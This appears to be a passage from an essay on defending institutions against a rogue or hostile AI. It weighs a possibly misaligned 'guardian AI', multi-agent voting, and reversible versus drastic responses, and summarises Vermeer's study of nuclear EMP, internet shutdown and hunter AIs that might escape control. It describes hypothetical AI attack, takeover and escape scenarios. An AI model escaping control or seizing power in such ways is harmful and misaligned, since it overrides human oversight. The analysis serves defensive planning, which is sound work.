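Nobody has built a guardian AI, and its value depends on how likely it is to be misaligned, whether hostile or badly mistaken. Suppose a hostile AI has a 20 per cent chance of attacking, and an attack would defeat the coalition 10 per cent of the time and a guardian 1 per cent of the time. The guardian then lowers the risk of defeat from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. If a misaligned guardian would be as bad as a defeat, the guardian is worth having only if its chance of being misaligned is below about 1.8 per cent.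 The limit is low because the guardian is a risk even if no attack comes.

A guardian that obeys its operators perfectly may still be dangerous, since it would give whoever controlled it power over everyone it protected. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that infrastructure able to withstand a superintelligence would also withstand one serving a rogue state or a company trying to seize power. Making AI systems obey their operators doesn't protect against operators who misuse them.

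Concentrating decisions also makes their quality less consistent. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when appointments are centralized, because the ability of whoever appoints them affects the whole system. Their model is about people, but a guardian that designed its own successors could pass on its faults in a similar way.

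As a compromise, the coalition could run five defensive agents from different suppliers and act when two of them raise the alarm. The agents could vote in seconds, so the coalition would keep most of the speed and some of the protection against error. Using different suppliers would not be enough if the agents had learned from the same data, because they could then share a blind spot, and an attacker that persuaded one of them might persuade the rest.

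### Matching the remedy to the action

The speed of a remedy is most valuable when a mistake is easy to undo:

| Response | Consequence of a mistake | Suitable way to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a password or isolating one server | Minutes or hours of inconvenience | Software, or any one institution |
| Cutting a hospital off from its partners | Delayed treatment, worse each hour | The hospital's own staff, for a fixed period |
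| Cutting power to a district | Possible deaths | A named official, after several independent alarms |
| Shutting down the internet or destroying electronics | Worldwide and partly permanent damage | Governments, under plans agreed beforehand |

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three of the most drastic responses. Vermeer chose them partly because the United States could conceivably carry them out alone and at short notice, which would avoid nearly all coordination overhead.

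One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space to create electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering an area the size of the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Building materials weaken the pulse, and data centres might keep working while the power grid that people depend on failed. Other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and strike back.

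Shutting down the internet would be hard because traffic has so many alternative routes. A shutdown would also stop essential services and cut many of the channels defenders use to coordinate. The remaining option is to release specialized AI programs that hunt the attacker. Vermeer regards these as speculative, and they might themselves escape control.

He concludes that acting alone and at short notice is risky and probably not enough. For such measures, governments would do better to speed up consent than to leave out the allies. They could settle beforehand what evidence they need, who has to agree, and how they would tell rivals what they were about to do. RAND's players wanted a channel to China for similar reasons.

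Reversible measures can give institutions time to make these slower decisions. Suppose any one of the twelve institutions may isolate a shared system for three hours, after which the measure ends unless a majority extends it. With the answering times in the consent model, at least seven institutions, a majority, reply within three hours about 97 per cent of the time. A false alarm isolates the system for at most three hours unless a majority makes the same mistake. The arrangement fails if the attacker can do irreversible damage before anyone isolates the system, or if isolation itself endangers patients. In those cases the hospital depends on the generators, backups and separate systems it already has.
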